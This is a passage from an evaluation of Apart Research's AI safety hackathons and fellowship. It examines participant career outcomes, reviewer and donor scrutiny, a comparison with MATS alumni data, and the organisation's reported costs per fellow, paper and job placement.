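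According to JaimeRV, Cameron Tice describes applying for an Apart hackathon as the moment life changed. Tice later founded Geodesic Research. Because Tice started an organisation instead of filling a vacancy, whether someone else would have filled the job matters less here. But the statement is vague about what Tice would have done otherwise, and JaimeRV names no other programme, employer or funder that helped.

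Other participants have shared the credit more explicitly. Joseph Miller, who was at MATS in late 2024, wrote that the hackathons "substantially accelerated / partly caused" Miller's move into full-time interpretability research. Nora Petrova said the hackathons led to an application to LASR Labs, where Petrova worked on a paper that a NeurIPS workshop accepted.

This sort of overlap is common. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. Of the 52 from Apart, 11 had done at least one other fellowship. Six had done one before Apart's and nine had done one after, so four had done both. Clay thinks people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles, which would make the real overlap larger. Clay also estimated that around 80% of all the alumni were working in AI safety, but didn't formally define what counted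 as that or give a separate figure for Apart.

Kran and JaimeRV both admitted gaps in Apart's career tracking, so Apart cannot know how typical its success stories are. In 2023 a donor, Yashvardhan Sharma, had recommended that Apart follow participants' careers, and in late 2024 Apart listed long-term tracking among its safeguards against having little effect on participants. The people Apart lost track of may include some successes, but they also include people who lost interest after a weekend.

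### What reviewers and donors asked

Renan Araujo, the 2023 donor who had run a hackathon site in Brazil, thought Apart made an outsized contribution to the search for talent. One participant at that site had already been through Araujo's programme but was no longer working on AI governance. This person led a team, won an honorary prize and used the project to get into the CHERI fellowship. Araujo's programme, Apart and CHERI could all reasonably count that as a success.

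Araujo was less sure about the quality of the research and wondered whether Apart put too much emphasis on publishing it. Kran replied that judges had generally been "pleasantly surprised" by what teams managed in a weekend, and that working towards publication was an underrated way to train researchers. Peer reviewers have since accepted some of the work. This is better evidence of quality than the impressions of judges Apart had invited, but it covers only a small fraction of the projects. The application's other two backers added little independent scrutiny, because Sharma mostly deferred to Araujo and Anton Makiievskyi relied on what others had said.

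Another Manifund reviewer, whose name is missing from Apart's reply, asked whether an application exaggerated. Apart Research answered that it had been careful and all its numbers were correct. This seems to be about the application from around the start of 2024. If so, the answer was too confident, because that application counted workshop papers as "conference papers" and called an average rating a net promoter score.

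The reviewer also asked how anyone could know that a participant who got a research post at Oxford would not have found something similar without Apart. Apart argued that a peer-reviewed paper is nearly essential for most research careers, and that its fellows were less likely to produce one without its help. To support the first claim, it cited fellows who had spent most of their job interviews discussing their Apart project. It conceded that evidence for the second was "harder to come by" and offered the fellows' own opinions.

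Apart's answer leaves open whether the employer would have found someone equally good. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Żurek expects research programmes to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. If junior researchers are that plentiful, many placements may change who gets a job without changing how much research gets done. Apart's case is stronger for people who bring experience from elsewhere, such as Quirke. Several commenters on the audit pointed out that programmes can also get people hired sooner or save employers some of the work of screening applicants.

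Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who just got into a programme with people who just missed it, since the two groups should be about equally able. Apart could use its judges' scores to find the teams just above and just below the cutoff for the Studio, then follow both groups. But only 45 people had been through the Studio by November 2025, so the study would probably need to include other programmes.

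It would also miss the hackathons, which are what Open Philanthropy paid for. Anyone can enter one, so there are usually no rejected applicants to compare with the participants. Oversubscribed local sites are an exception, such as the one in Bogotá, which turned away about two thirds of its applicants in 2026, although they could presumably have taken part online.

### How does Apart compare with MATS?

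In 2023, Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had influenced their careers. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that about 60% listed a programme or organisation the team funded among their top four influences. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours at 20%.

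Apart is not among the common answers, but this is weak evidence about its effect, because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022 and Apart held its first hackathon in September 2022. Asya also warns that the funder found some respondents through organisations doing this kind of work, and that people may have named programmes they knew the funder supported.

The accounts Asya collected also show how hard it is to divide credit for a career. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, said Apollo would not exist without MATS, but also credited personal grants, encouragement from other researchers, and Apollo's initial donors. If each of these contributors claimed Apollo as its own achievement, Apollo would be counted several times.

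MATS has published more about its alumni than Apart has. In 2024, it surveyed people from its first four programmes and received 72 replies (a 46% response rate). Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Apart's placements cover fewer than 29% of its fellows and include only jobs at organisations, so the fairer comparison is with MATS's 49%. If none of the people who didn't reply had such a job, the share for all those surveyed would be about 23%. MATS probably does place a larger share of its people, but this can't be proved from these figures.

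Even if MATS had clearly better results than Apart, the difference would partly reflect whom MATS admits. MATS (2026) reports making 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, or roughly one in 18. Apart's fellowship is selective too, but it draws on hackathons that anyone can enter, and its fellows work part-time.

Among the MATS alumni who replied in 2024, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters sees this as a sign that MATS may select people who would have entered the field anyway. The same concern applies to Apart, whose fellows get no stipend by default, though giving up ten hours a week is a smaller sacrifice than leaving a job.

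MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. It warned that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and treated the results as an upper bound on its effect. The same caution applies to Apart's survey figures.

Open Philanthropy may know more than it has published. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in reply to the audit that the funder had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees, but Apart was a small grantee.

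### What do the unit costs leave out?

In late 2024, Apart told donors that its hackathons cost as little as $30 per participant and that its direct costs were about $3,303 per fellow and $7,266 per paper. It has since quoted higher prices. The mid-2025 figures below come from its fundraising appeal, and the November figures come from JaimeRV.

| | Late 2024 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
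| Hackathon participant | $30 at the lowest | about $67 | about $42 |
| Fellow | $3,303 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Paper | $7,266 | $25,000 | – |

The $30 figure is a best case, and it probably leaves out most of the staff time. Apart's 2023 budget for five hackathons was $50,000. With about 70 people at each event, that comes to about $143 per participant, but only $43 without the project manager's pay. The cost per person who finishes a project is higher still, because many participants never submit one.

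Apart said that the cost per fellow could be "close to zero" if fellows won research grants of their own. Another funder would then be paying, and the research would cost just as much. By November 2025, partners were giving each fellow over $5,000 in free computing, on top of the $5,000 Apart asked donors for. Fellows also contribute at least 130 to 260 hours of mostly unpaid work.

The $7,266 includes "staff support", though Apart does not say whose time it counted. Apart also says the figure allows for teams that fail to publish, but this is hard to reconcile with its own cost of $3,303 per fellow. It has had nearly five fellows for every peer-reviewed paper, which would come to about $15,800 per paper.

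Apart's unit costs seem to leave out a lot of its spending. At those rates, the 70 fellows it supported in 2024 and the roughly 850 hackathon participants it added that year would have cost about $257,000. Apart raised over $500,000 in the 12 months to late 2024. It may have saved some of that, but it also had to pay for management, fundraising and administration.

Apart planned to publish 10 to 15 papers in 2025 on a budget of $954,800. That works out to $64,000 to $95,000 per paper, which overstates their cost because the budget would also have paid for hackathons and training. Apart's fellowship may be cheap by the standards of the field, even with more of the staff costs included. MATS paid each participant $4,800 a month in summer 2023, nearly as much as Apart asks donors to give for a whole fellowship.

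### The cost of a placement

Other funders paid for most of Apart's work, so counting only Open Philanthropy's grants understates the cost per placement. The $291,330 in its grant descriptions comes to about $9,700 for each of Apart's 30 placements. The $680,000 that Apart raised in the year to mid-2025 alone comes to about $22,700 per placement, and the total over Apart's lifetime must be higher.

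Apart had already counted 26 of the 30 placements by mid-2025, only about six months after the second and larger grant. Much of that money therefore can't have helped those people find their jobs. The grants were for hackathons, but many of the people placed had also been through the fellowship.

The calculation also assumes that none of the 30 would have found a safety job without Apart. If only ten of them needed Apart to find one, the same year's income would come to $68,000 for each of those ten. But dividing by placements leaves out the value of the papers, the test tasks for METR, and the people who used what they learned without changing jobs.
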